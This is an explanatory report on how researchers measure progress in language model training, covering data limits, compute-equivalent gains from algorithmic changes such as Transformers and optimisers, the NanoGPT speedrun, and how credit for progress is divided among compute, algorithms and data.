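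Forethought thinks the amount of data will matter least. Better algorithms can reduce the data needed for a given ability, and researchers can use the same data in many experiments. If AI researchers found a method that learned as efficiently as people do, other AI systems could use it to learn most jobs from as much experience as a human worker needs. Forethought expects such a method to work well outside the tasks it was developed on, as AlphaZero's did when it mastered both chess and Go.

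Quality is more of a problem. Developers now improve their data by selecting the best human work and paying experts for more, but this won't help once models are better than the experts. The models would then have to produce better examples themselves, for instance by working on each answer for longer.

Models would have little text from which to learn about new research methods. Today's models learned about the Transformer from many articles, tutorials and programs. If an AI system invented a replacement, almost nothing would have been written about it, and later models might understand it poorly. Models could write their own training material, but Forethought accepts that they often learn less from synthetic text than from human text. Forethought would be surprised if these problems more than doubled the length of the period of rapid progress.

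That conclusion depends on a large improvement in learning efficiency that nobody has yet achieved. Forethought says it is unclear how much more efficient language model training has become. It also thinks that limits on the amount and quality of text have already reduced the gains from larger pre-training runs, and that a lack of suitable data could significantly delay the automation of AI research.

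## Algorithms: what improved and how the gain is measured

Researchers usually measure improvements in algorithms by the computation they save. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this for image recognition. They trained networks published between 2012 and 2019 on ImageNet until each matched the 79.1% top-5 accuracy of their copy of AlexNet, and counted the operations this training took. AlexNet needed 44 times as many as EfficientNet-b0, the most efficient network of 2019, so the compute required had halved about every 16 months. Moore's law, the long-running trend in chip improvement, would have made hardware about 11 times as efficient over the same period.

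A network can save compute by needing fewer passes through the images or fewer operations per pass. The table gives both savings relative to AlexNet. A figure below 1 means the network used more operations per pass than AlexNet.

| Network | Saving from fewer passes | Saving per pass | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
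| EfficientNet-b0 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

The measured saving depends on details of the training. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its training had stopped there, the total saving would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also lowered the newer networks' learning rates smoothly instead of in sudden drops, which often raised the measured saving by a factor of two to four with little effect on final accuracy.

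Their method also can't measure how much AlexNet improved on earlier systems, because none of them had reached its accuracy. Hernandez and Brown thought such first achievements were probably a larger part of progress than the later reductions in compute. For example, they suggested that scaling up a 2013 game-playing method to AlphaGo's level in Go could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo.

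### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, introduced the term compute-equivalent gain for a related measure. They studied improvements made after a model's main training, such as fine-tuning it to use a web browser, and estimated how much extra training compute would have raised its score by the same amount. Most of the improvements were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some were worth more than a 20-fold increase.

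Gundlach and colleagues define the gain as a function of scale, f(C). If a model trained with the old method uses compute C, the new method reaches the same performance with C/f(C). For example, if f(10²⁰) = 4, the new method needs only 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to match the old method at 10²⁰ FLOP.

Suppose the loss above the unavoidable minimum falls in proportion to C^(−p) with the old method and C^(−q) with the new one. Setting the two losses equal gives:

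f(C) = k × C^(1 − p/q)

Here k is a constant. If the two exponents are equal, the gain is the same at every scale. If q is larger, the gain keeps growing with compute, so any single figure for it holds at only one scale.

Many estimates assume that the gain is the same at every scale. Hernandez and Brown multiplied the 25-fold saving they had measured up to 2018 by the 300,000-fold growth in the compute of the largest training runs, and concluded that "effective" compute had grown 7.5 million-fold. This applies a saving measured on small networks to much larger ones, though they thought 25 was probably too low. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also assumes in its main estimate that the gain doesn't depend on scale. Testing this assumption would require leading models trained with very different amounts of compute, and there were too few.

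### Attention, optimisers and normalisation

An LSTM's running memory has a fixed size, so a name from 500 tokens earlier is available only if it has survived 500 updates. A Transformer keeps separate information for every token in the passage. At each position, attention compares the current token with all the earlier ones, turns the comparisons into weights, and uses those weights to combine the earlier tokens' information. The model can therefore retrieve the name directly. However, doubling the length of the passage roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

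Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, estimate the Transformer's compute-equivalent gain at between 20 and 50, using training-compute figures from the paper that introduced the architecture. In one comparison, a Transformer trained with 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP performed about as well as a translation system trained with 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. But that system was an ensemble, so part of the difference came from training several networks.

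An optimiser is the rule that turns slopes into changes in the parameters. Plain gradient descent multiplies every slope by the same learning rate, which may be too large for some parameters and too small for others. Adam keeps a running record of the size of each parameter's slopes and uses it to adjust that parameter's steps. Gundlach and colleagues found that AdamW, a variant of Adam, made training about 1.67 times as efficient as carefully tuned gradient descent. Muon, a newer optimiser, treats a layer's parameters as a single matrix and evens out the step size across directions.

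Normalisation rescales the numbers passed between layers. Without it, they can grow or shrink as they move through a deep network, which makes training unstable. Batch normalisation calculates the scale from a whole batch of examples, while layer normalisation calculates it from each example separately, which works better for text of varying length. Sanderson and colleagues cite an experiment in which an LSTM with layer normalisation needed 60% as many training steps. In Gundlach and colleagues' tests, normalising the input to each block of layers instead of its output made training 1.87 times as efficient.

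Attention by itself ignores word order, so a Transformer needs information about each token's position. Rotary encoding rotates the vectors used in attention by an angle that depends on the position, so each comparison between two tokens depends on the distance between them. Gundlach and colleagues measured a gain of 1.44 over the original Transformer's position encoding, and Sanderson and colleagues estimated 1.7 from published results.

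### Mixture-of-experts and the balance of size and data

In a mixture-of-experts model, a small routing network sends each token to a few of many "expert" subnetworks, so the model can have far more parameters without using more operations per token. After reviewing published comparisons, Gundlach and colleagues put the training gain at no more than about twofold. Sanderson and colleagues estimate a 7- to 11-fold gain. Their upper figure comes from comparing the 30.8 million chip-hours used to train the largest Llama 3.1 model with the 2.8 million used for DeepSeek-V3. They acknowledge that the models used different chips and that DeepSeek-V3 had other improvements, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of mixture-of-experts.

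Switching from Kaplan's balance of model size and data to Chinchilla's requires no change to the architecture. For a budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, Kaplan's rule recommends about 50 billion parameters and 43 billion tokens, or less than one token per parameter. The rule adds data so slowly that the shortage grows with the budget, and so does the gain from correcting it. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 3.7-fold gain at this budget using Chinchilla's published constants, but the corrected constants give a gain of about 2.4-fold.

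### Why separate gains don't multiply

Gundlach and colleagues measured most of these changes through ablation. In each test, they replaced one modern part of a small Transformer (3.6 million parameters) with its older counterpart and calculated how much more compute the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3. Most of the gains were small. A newer activation function (the formula each unit applies to its input) reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.17, and the choice of learning-rate schedule changed it by less than 5%.

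Anson Ho and colleagues estimated from published results that language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, but the changes tested in later experiments together explained less than a tenfold gain. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that the modern Transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, while a direct comparison found it 7.9 times as efficient. For four changes made since the original Transformer, the separate gains multiplied to 3.55, but the combined gain was 1.33 when measured from fitted curves and 2.7 when measured from individual training runs.

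The parts of a modern model probably depend on each other, so testing an old part in a modern system exaggerates how much its replacement contributed. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in a Model T.

Rough estimates from other research suggest a 2-fold gain from mixture-of-experts, 3-fold from better datasets and 1.6-fold from better ways of dividing text into tokens. Multiplying all three together with the 7.9 gives only 76, about 1/290 of Ho and colleagues' estimate.

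### A lead that grows with compute

Much of this gap disappears if some gains grow with scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes and fitted a power law to each. The Transformer's compute advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9-fold at a loss of 5.3 to 29-fold at a lower target loss. The exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern Transformer. By the formula for f(C), each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute therefore nearly doubles the gain from switching to a Transformer. An older-style Transformer had an exponent of 0.089, so later changes to the architecture hardly affected the exponent.

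Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a large training run in 2023. The shares are calculated from the logarithms of the gains.

| Change | Gain | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's balance to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Changes with the same gain at every scale | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | 3,360 | 100% |

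The total corresponds to a gain of about 2.1 times a year from 2012 to 2023, and 88% of the total comes from the two changes whose gains grow with scale. The first version of the paper gave a total of 6,930, and the abstract on the website of ICML, a machine learning conference, still gives that figure.

The current total is about 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' estimate. It leaves out the gains from better datasets (roughly 3 times) and better tokenisation (roughly 1.6 times), which together would close most of the gap.

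The largest Transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters and used roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 figure extrapolates the curves by a factor of about 60,000. Gundlach and colleagues tested how the total gain would change if the difference between the LSTM's and Transformer's exponents were 25% larger or smaller. When they held the curves in place at 10¹⁶ FLOP, within the range they had measured, the gain varied from 485 to 35,860. When they changed the exponent without holding the curve in place, it varied from 17 to 2.16 million, though this also changes the predicted losses for models they had trained.

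Better tuning of the LSTMs might also have narrowed the gap, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers but have published little on scaling LSTMs. Other evidence on the slopes is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study of speech models in which Transformers also improved faster with scale, but a translation study found little difference between Transformers and a Transformer-LSTM hybrid. The conclusion that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale is safer than the 3,360 figure.

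### The choice of reference method

If a gain depends on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on the model used for comparison. Suppose developers train a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each with more compute than the last, and change nothing else. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the models' compute-equivalent gain over LSTMs would grow by about 63% a year, because an LSTM would fall further behind at each new scale. The gain over ordinary (dense) Transformers would stay at about 2.

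Both figures describe the same models. A developer who already uses Transformers can't get the 63% without inventing something new, because that growth comes from applying an old invention at a larger scale. Small developers also benefit less from such inventions. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better algorithms might bring only about a 20-fold gain, compared with 32-fold from Moore's law.

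### Testing which gains need large models

Sanderson and colleagues divide algorithmic improvements into compute-independent ones, which help at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help mainly in large models. They tested several improvements on two GPT-2-style models, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. A gain below 1 means the change made training less efficient.

| Change | Gain, smaller model | Gain, larger model |
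|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Multi-query attention saves memory by sharing some of the data stored for the attention calculation, and sparse attention compares each token with only some of the earlier ones. Both did badly on the smaller model but about as well as the standard method on the larger one, as Sanderson and colleagues had expected.

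The results only weakly support the division into compute-independent and compute-dependent changes. The combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent changes fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. Neither compute-dependent change showed a gain above 1, so the evidence that they help at scale comes from other studies. The figures for sparse attention are also inconsistent, because it reached a lower loss than the unmodified larger model and so should have had a gain above 1.

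Henry Josephson, one of the researchers, suggested in Epoch AI's newsletter that compute-dependent improvements made up perhaps 99% of the cumulative historical gain. If so, researchers need a lot of computation to find the best algorithms as well as to use them. Tom Davidson objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though few organisations can afford the largest runs. Josephson replied that leading companies' "small" experiments may use dozens or hundreds of H100 chips, enough to reveal improvements that a university team would miss.

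### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 as fast as possible, using eight H100 chips and text from FineWeb. That loss is about the level of a 2024 reproduction of the smallest GPT-2. Contestants can change the architecture and the training procedure, but the data stays the same and the model must keep close to 124 million active parameters. The contest therefore measures algorithmic progress in the strict sense, except that some of the gains come from faster software.

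METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records in the NanoGPT speedrun by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. The record training time fell unevenly from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record reached 3 minutes by January 2025, stayed near there until July, then fell to 2 minutes and 20 seconds over the next three months.

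Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates that almost all of the speed-up came from doing fewer operations, and that faster software contributed a factor of only about 1.1. That leaves a roughly 28-fold saving in computation. He spreads this over the seven years since GPT-2 came out in 2019, which gives a factor of about 1.6 per year.

Counting only from the start of the contest would give a gain of more than sixfold a year, but much of the early progress came from applying research published since GPT-2. METR found that only one of the first 20 records, the one that introduced Muon, was based on an idea invented in the contest, compared with a third of the later ones. METR also cites a separate analysis by Parker Whitfill with a similar yearly rate.

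The rate is close to the 1.58 times a year that Gundlach derives from the LSTM and Transformer experiments for models trained with about 10¹⁸ FLOP. But from 2019 to 2023, the years that both estimates cover, the experiments imply a total gain of 2.85 times and the speedrun implies 6.77 times.

Some of the speedrun's tricks probably don't work on larger models, and contestants may have tuned their programs too closely to this one test. However, developers of large models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 have adopted Muon, and the speedrun's improvements gave similar gains on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The starting point is also uncertain, because OpenAI published few details of GPT-2's training. Gundlach used AI models to estimate the operations behind each record and to classify the improvements, then spot-checked the classifications. The public records leave out failed attempts, so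 they don't show how much research each gain required.

### Saving computation and making large runs possible

Some important improvements hardly reduce the number of operations. FlashAttention divides the attention calculation into blocks small enough to fit in a chip's fast memory, so the chip spends less time waiting for data from its slower main memory. Sanderson and colleagues give it a compute-equivalent gain of 1, because the number of operations stays about the same, but report that it runs two to four times as fast as standard attention. In their own experiments, it cut training time from 106 to 83 minutes for the smaller model and from 484 to 320 minutes for the larger one. It also lets models work with passages around four times as long.

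Other methods make a large run less likely to fail. Gundlach and colleagues note that normalisation and learning-rate schedules can improve stability even where they save little computation. Hernandez and Brown couldn't get ShuffleNet to learn without batch normalisation, though they suspected that carefully chosen starting values would have helped. The compute-equivalent gain has no finite value in such a case, because no amount of compute would let the old method match the new one.

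Developers also need better software just to keep their chips busy as training runs use more of them. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that this work is almost invisible in measures of efficiency. If a company trains a much larger model at the same utilisation as the year before, the usual accounting shows more computation and no algorithmic progress, even if the old software could not have supported the larger run.

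The falling cost of reproducing GPT-2 gives a rough idea of how much such methods save. Training its largest version cost an estimated $43,000 to $50,000 in 2019, and Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, reproduced it for $672 in 2024. Gundlach attributes a factor of about 10 to cheaper hardware and 3 to fewer operations, which leaves a little over 2 for better use of the chips and other software improvements. Some of these inputs could be wrong by a factor of four, so the true saving from that last group could be negligible or several times larger.

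## Dividing the credit: how much progress came from each input

Developers usually increase compute and improve data and algorithms at the same time, and each can make the others more useful. For example, the Transformer helped developers use more chips, and its advantage over the LSTM appears to grow with compute. Any division of the credit therefore needs a rule for assigning gains that depend on two inputs together.

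### Sharing credit when inputs interact

Suppose a model scores 20 on a test. More compute alone would raise the score to 50, better algorithms alone would raise it to 30, and both together would raise it to 80. Added separately, compute contributes 30 points and algorithms contribute 10, which leaves 20 points of the 60-point gain unassigned. Removing each input separately from the final model assigns too much credit. The score falls by 50 points without the extra compute and by 30 without the better algorithms, which gives 80 points of credit for a 60-point gain.

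Shapley values, a method from game theory, solve this by averaging over every order in which the inputs could have been added.

| Order | Credit to compute | Credit to algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Compute first | 30 | 30 |
| Algorithms first | 50 | 10 |
| Average | 40 | 20 |

The credits now add up to 60, and compute gets two-thirds of it. With four inputs, there are 24 orders to average over.

Giving equal weight to every order of adding the inputs is a convention. The better algorithms add 10 points for a developer without the extra compute and 30 points for one who has it. The average of 20 is a fair way to share credit for past progress, but neither developer would gain 20 points by adopting the algorithms.

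### Language models from 2012 to 2023

The standard estimates for language models come from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for over 400 models, mostly from published papers, and could use 231 of them. Each had a known release date, number of parameters, amount of training text, and loss on either Wikipedia articles or the Penn Treebank.

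The researchers started from Chinchilla's formula and assumed that parameters and tokens both become more effective over time:

effective N = N × e^(a × years)

effective D = D × e^(b × years)

If a later model reaches a lower loss than its size and training text would predict, the fitted values of a and b rise. The results imply that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every 8 months, or fell by a factor of 2.8 a year. Ho and colleagues call this algorithmic progress, though it includes gains from better data.

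They then used Shapley values to divide the improvement in perplexity between pairs of models.

| Improvement | More parameters | More data | Better use of parameters | Better use of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 13% | 47% | 5% | 36% |
| Recurrent network (2012) to GPT-3 | 49% | 32% | 2% | 17% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-3 | 57% | 36% | 1% | 6% |

Epoch AI estimates that more compute and training data account for 60–95% of the progress between the pairs of models it compared, and algorithms for 5–40%. The algorithms' share is smaller for later models. Ho and colleagues found no sign that algorithmic progress had slowed, so they think the main reason is that developers began to increase compute much faster around 2018.

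The uncertainty around the 8-month figure differs between versions of the paper. The first version gives a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months, or gains of 1.8- to 5.3-fold a year. In the NeurIPS version, Ho and colleagues give a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months, or 1.5- to 64-fold a year. They also raise the algorithms' share of the improvement between the 2012 network and GPT-3 from 19% to 24%, and attribute that whole share to better use of data. Anson Ho later wrote in Epoch AI's newsletter that small changes to the fitting could move most of the gain from data to parameters, though the overall rate was more stable.

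Small differences in the halving time also compound. Ho and colleagues estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, which corresponds to a halving time of about 7.5 months. With 8.4 months, the central estimate from the first version's preferred formula, the gain would be about 7,400-fold. The researchers warned against taking the total too literally, because no two models in their data showed a gain of even 10,000-fold.

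Over the same period, training compute grew about a million-fold. Multiplying this by the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency gives a combined increase of 22 billion-fold, and compute accounts for 58% of it on a logarithmic scale. This is lower than most of the Shapley shares because this calculation divides the growth in inputs, whereas the Shapley analysis divides the improvement in perplexity.

### The best models and all the others

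*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It relates each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, to its training compute, the period in which it was released, and the company that made it. It treats any differences in score that these factors don't explain as specific to the model.

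Compute explains 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models. It accounts for much more of the best models' performance, with 77% for Llama 2 70B, the leader in the first year of the data, and 88% for GPT-4.5, the leader in the last nine months. The paper summarizes compute's share for the leading models as 80–90%.

The two results are compatible. If all developers used the same amount of compute, it would explain none of the differences between their models, even if every model depended on it. Many of the 809 models are small and differ in their training data and fine-tuning as well as in compute. But developers of the leading models reached their scores largely by using far more compute than anyone had before.

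But the frontier result depends on uncertain compute estimates. Mertens and colleagues say that compute for the top models grew almost 5,000-fold. Meta trained Llama 2 70B on 2 trillion tokens, which comes to 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP by the 6ND rule. A 5,000-fold increase from there would put GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5 implies an increase of only about 76-fold.

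Over roughly the same period, Mertens and colleagues found that methods shared across the industry made training 7.5 times as efficient. Leaving company and model effects aside, compute's share of the two gains on a logarithmic scale would be 81% if it grew 5,000-fold and 68% if it grew 76-fold. Compute would still be the largest contributor, but by a smaller margin. (The regression would also need refitting, so 68% is only a rough guide.)

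Among smaller models, compute efficiency varies widely between companies and between models from the same company. Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft got about 60 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, and DeepSeek 2.3 times as much. Within a single company, after adjusting for release dates, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

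An experiment with people gives a more even split. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to work with one of 13 language models or with none. Each year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8%, and a tenfold increase in training compute cut it by 6.3%. Merali attributes 56% of the gains to compute and 44% to algorithms, including better training data. The yearly effect was barely statistically significant, so the true split could be quite different.

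### Where these accounts put data

These studies split most of the credit for data between compute and algorithms, counting more text towards compute and better text towards algorithms. Ho and colleagues list the amount of data separately, but their 60–95% for compute includes it. They acknowledge that they can't tell whether later models needed less text because the text was better or because the algorithms made better use of it.

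Mertens and colleagues include good datasets and larger models used as teachers in a company's "secret sauce". Microsoft's apparent 60-fold advantage is probably due in large part to its Phi models, which it trained largely on synthetic text. The 6ND rule leaves out the compute used to generate that text.

According to Epoch AI, the best case for crediting most software progress to data comes from the AI researcher Beren Millidge. He argued in 2025 that Alibaba's Qwen3 models have practically the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2 but perform far better, mainly because of their training data. Llama 2's training data was mostly ordinary web pages, whereas Qwen3's included large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions. He compared the two models to children taking the same exam, one who had never been to school and one who had prepared for it since birth.

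Millidge thought this was easy to miss because nobody releases the models that would reveal it, such as a model the size of GPT-4 trained on data like GPT-3's. He also pointed out that two data companies, Scale AI and Surge AI, each earned roughly $1 billion a year, mostly from AI developers.

He based the argument on experience, without detailed measurements. The Qwen3 comparison also mixes quality with quantity, since Alibaba trained on 36 trillion tokens and Meta on 2 trillion. But architecture alone doesn't seem to explain the fastest estimates of progress. Anson Ho calculates that a tenfold gain each year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, and their algorithms don't look different enough to explain such a large gain. He also notes that models improved in 2025 without much growth in training compute. Better data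 could explain this more easily than algorithms whose advantage grows with compute.

Millidge suggested training old and new model designs on old and new datasets, using the same compute, to see whether the new designs or the new datasets help more. He expected the datasets to help more.

### Crossing model recipes with datasets

In September 2026 Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author Han published an experiment of this kind. They chose one published model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes, which covered the architecture, optimiser and other training settings, ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training text, to UltraFineWeb, whose developers used a classifier to select text likely to improve a model's performance.

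Patel and Han trained models from scratch on combinations of these, using between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP per model, and looked for the best model size for each amount of compute. They kept the tokeniser, batch size and passage length the same. Losses are hard to compare across different training texts, so they compared the models' average scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice tests.

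At 10¹⁹ FLOP, moving from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one was equivalent to a 12.0-fold increase in compute, and moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one was equivalent to a 3.7-fold increase. Patel and Han describe the gain from data as 3.24 times the gain from models. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two-thirds of the combined gain.

If the gains from the recipe and the dataset were independent, replacing both should have given 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44-fold. Patel and Han measured a joint gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Their error range of 1.49 to 1.65 times a year corresponds to 11- to 20-fold, so the difference is larger than the reported error. The separate gains overstate the combined one, as they did for the changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested.

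Shapley values can divide the 15-fold gain between data and recipe, assuming that both separate gains were measured from the 2019 combination. Adding the new data first gives a 12-fold gain and leaves 1.25-fold for the new recipe. Adding the recipe first gives 3.7-fold and leaves about 4-fold for the data. Averaging the logarithms over the two orders gives about 7-fold from data and 2.1-fold from the recipe, or 72% and 28% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

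Patel and Han concluded that the gains from recipes and datasets were mostly independent. In a test of all 49 combinations of recipe and dataset at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, adding one number for the recipe and one for the dataset explained 88% of the variation in scores. But even when gains in points add up, the corresponding compute savings may not multiply, because a point can take more compute to gain at one level of performance than at another. Each combination also had only one training run.

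Some results show how much the choice of dataset matters. Models trained on The Pile, a later collection that includes research papers, patents, legal opinions and code, did much worse than models trained on OpenWebText. Those subjects probably helped little on the chosen benchmarks, which consist mostly of questions in ordinary English. The newer GPT-NeoX recipe did worse than the GPT-2 recipe at the largest budget, although it had the lower loss on one of the web datasets.

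The largest budget was also only about 1/30,000 of GPT-3's training compute. Small models can store less, so poor text may harm them more than large ones. Patel and Han also think model research probably contributed most by making large runs possible, which their experiment couldn't measure. For both reasons, data's share could be smaller in the leading models.

Other omissions could make the estimate of data's share too low. The experiment didn't test synthetic text or material from paid experts. It also shows little about the benefits of having more text, because at Chinchilla's ratio a model trained with 10¹⁹ FLOP would need about 6 billion tokens, and even OpenWebText has around 9 billion.

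### Better text or better use of it

Gundlach is more sceptical about data quality. Andrej Karpathy reproduced the largest GPT-2 using FineWeb-Edu as training data. His model matched the original's score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, after training on fewer than 30 billion tokens, whereas OpenAI had used an estimated 100 billion. For the smallest GPT-2, he needed fewer than 10 billion tokens, about a tenth of the original amount.

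Gundlach argues that much of this saving came from how the developers used the text. OpenAI probably repeated its smaller dataset about ten times, while the reproductions used fresh text throughout. Karpathy also balanced model size and data better. OpenAI could have saved much of the compute by collecting more text of the same quality and improving that balance. Gundlach estimates that better text, for a dataset of the same size, accounts for only a two- to fourfold gain.

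That is well below Patel and Han's 12-fold. Repetition probably doesn't explain the difference, because their models were small enough to train on fresh text even with the oldest dataset. The tests may explain more of it. Gundlach notes that FineWeb-Edu might resemble HellaSwag especially closely without being better text in general, and the same concern applies to Patel and Han's ten benchmarks. Gundlach finds the case for data more convincing on specialised tests such as FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

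*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a rough breakdown for nanochat, a later program by Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training it cost $73, about 600 times less than GPT-2. The post suggests factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms, 2.5 for software optimisation and 8 for better data. Excluding hardware, data accounts for about 45% of the remaining gain on a logarithmic scale. The factors are guesses chosen to fit the known total, so the split is plausible but not measured.

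### Yearly rates from 1.6-fold to 60-fold

Recent estimates of the overall rate of software progress are mostly higher than the 2.8-fold a year from 2012 to 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind published in December 2025, combines the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. It then separates compute from software using this formula:

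capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much capability improves with more compute, and b rises as software improves. The researchers estimated k within three families of Llama models, because models in a family share the same algorithms and data, and found an average of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of about 6 each year (e^(0.297/0.168)).

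The estimated rate is very sensitive to k because the calculation divides by it. The Llama 2 family gave k = 0.20 and a rate of about 4× a year, while the Llama 3.1 family gave k = 0.12 and about 20× a year. A lower k means that compute helps less, so software must have done more to produce the same improvement. Each family had only four models, and the full range was 1× to 50× a year.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, produced still higher estimates. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the least training compute any model had used to reach each of a set of fixed levels on an index of model capability. The median reduction was 16-fold a year, and an average using subjective weights was 60-fold. The post's forecast for the following year was about 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

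Anson Ho reviewed the evidence in February 2026 and gave a best guess of 10 times a year, including post-training, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50 times. The table compares the main studies. Its rates for Mertens and colleagues and for Ho and colleagues are converted from their published figures.

| Study | Data | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 231 models, 2012–2023 | Loss on standard texts | 2.8× a year; compute and data 60–95% of gains |
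| Mertens and colleagues | 809 models, 2022–2025 | MMLU-Pro score | About 3.5× a year; compute 80–90% at the frontier, 32% across all models |
| Merali | Over 500 professionals using 13 models | Time per task | Compute 56%, algorithms and data quality 44% |
| Patel and Han | 7 recipes and 7 datasets, up to 10¹⁹ FLOP | Ten benchmarks | 1.57× a year; data 12.0×, models 3.7× over six years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 179 models, 38 benchmarks | Combined capability scale | 6× a year (range 1–50×) |
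| MIRI | Models from 2023–2025 | Capability index | 16–60× a year |

Much of the spread comes from the choice of models. MIRI measures how fast developers can catch up with an existing level of capability, which they can do partly by distillation. In Mertens and colleagues' data, the compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro, after adjusting for guessing, fell 50-fold among major developers and almost 8,000-fold when small developers were included. Over the 26 months from January 2023 to March 2025, those falls would be about 6-fold a year, close to the central estimates of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and 60-fold a year, close to MIRI's upper estimate.

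Fitting lines to a few record-setting models can also produce absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Epoch AI points out that this pace would imply an efficiency gain of 5¹², or about 244 million times, a year.

The studies also measure different kinds of performance. Training data that resembles a benchmark can raise a model's score on it without much reducing the model's loss on Wikipedia articles. Estimates based on benchmarks therefore include more of the gains from targeted data, and may overstate progress on other tasks. Patel and Han also used benchmarks but found a low rate of progress, perhaps because their models were too small to benefit from algorithms that mainly help at scale.

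### Whitfill's criticism

Even perfectly measured historical data can be misleading if developers choose their compute or data according to the quality of their algorithms. Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) showed how this could affect the result of Ho and colleagues, whose formula assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given time.

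Suppose one developer has excellent algorithms and trains on 1 trillion tokens, while a rival with weaker algorithms needs 2 trillion to reach the same loss. An analyst who assumes their algorithms are equally good will conclude that the extra trillion tokens did nothing. The analyst will therefore underestimate the value of data and attribute too much of any later improvement to the passage of time, which the formula treats as algorithmic progress. If the developers with the best algorithms also use the most data, the analyst will instead overestimate the value of data and give algorithms too little credit.

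In Chinchilla-style experiments, which keep the algorithms fixed, the exponent for data is about 0.37. Ho and colleagues' historical data gave about 0.04. Their formula divides the yearly improvement by the exponent, so Whitfill calculates that they may have overstated the yearly rate, measured in log units, by a factor of about nine. By his account, they found that data became about 2.5 times as effective each year, a rate of roughly 0.9 log units. A ninth of that would be 0.1 log units, or about 1.1 times as effective each year.

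Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate, since the exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the scale of the models in their dataset. Whitfill also simulated the bias with a true growth rate of 45% a year. The method gave 16.5% when better algorithms tended to go with more data (a correlation of 0.5), and 93% when they tended to go with less (a correlation of −0.5). The size of these errors depends on how much algorithm quality varies between developers, which he had to assume.

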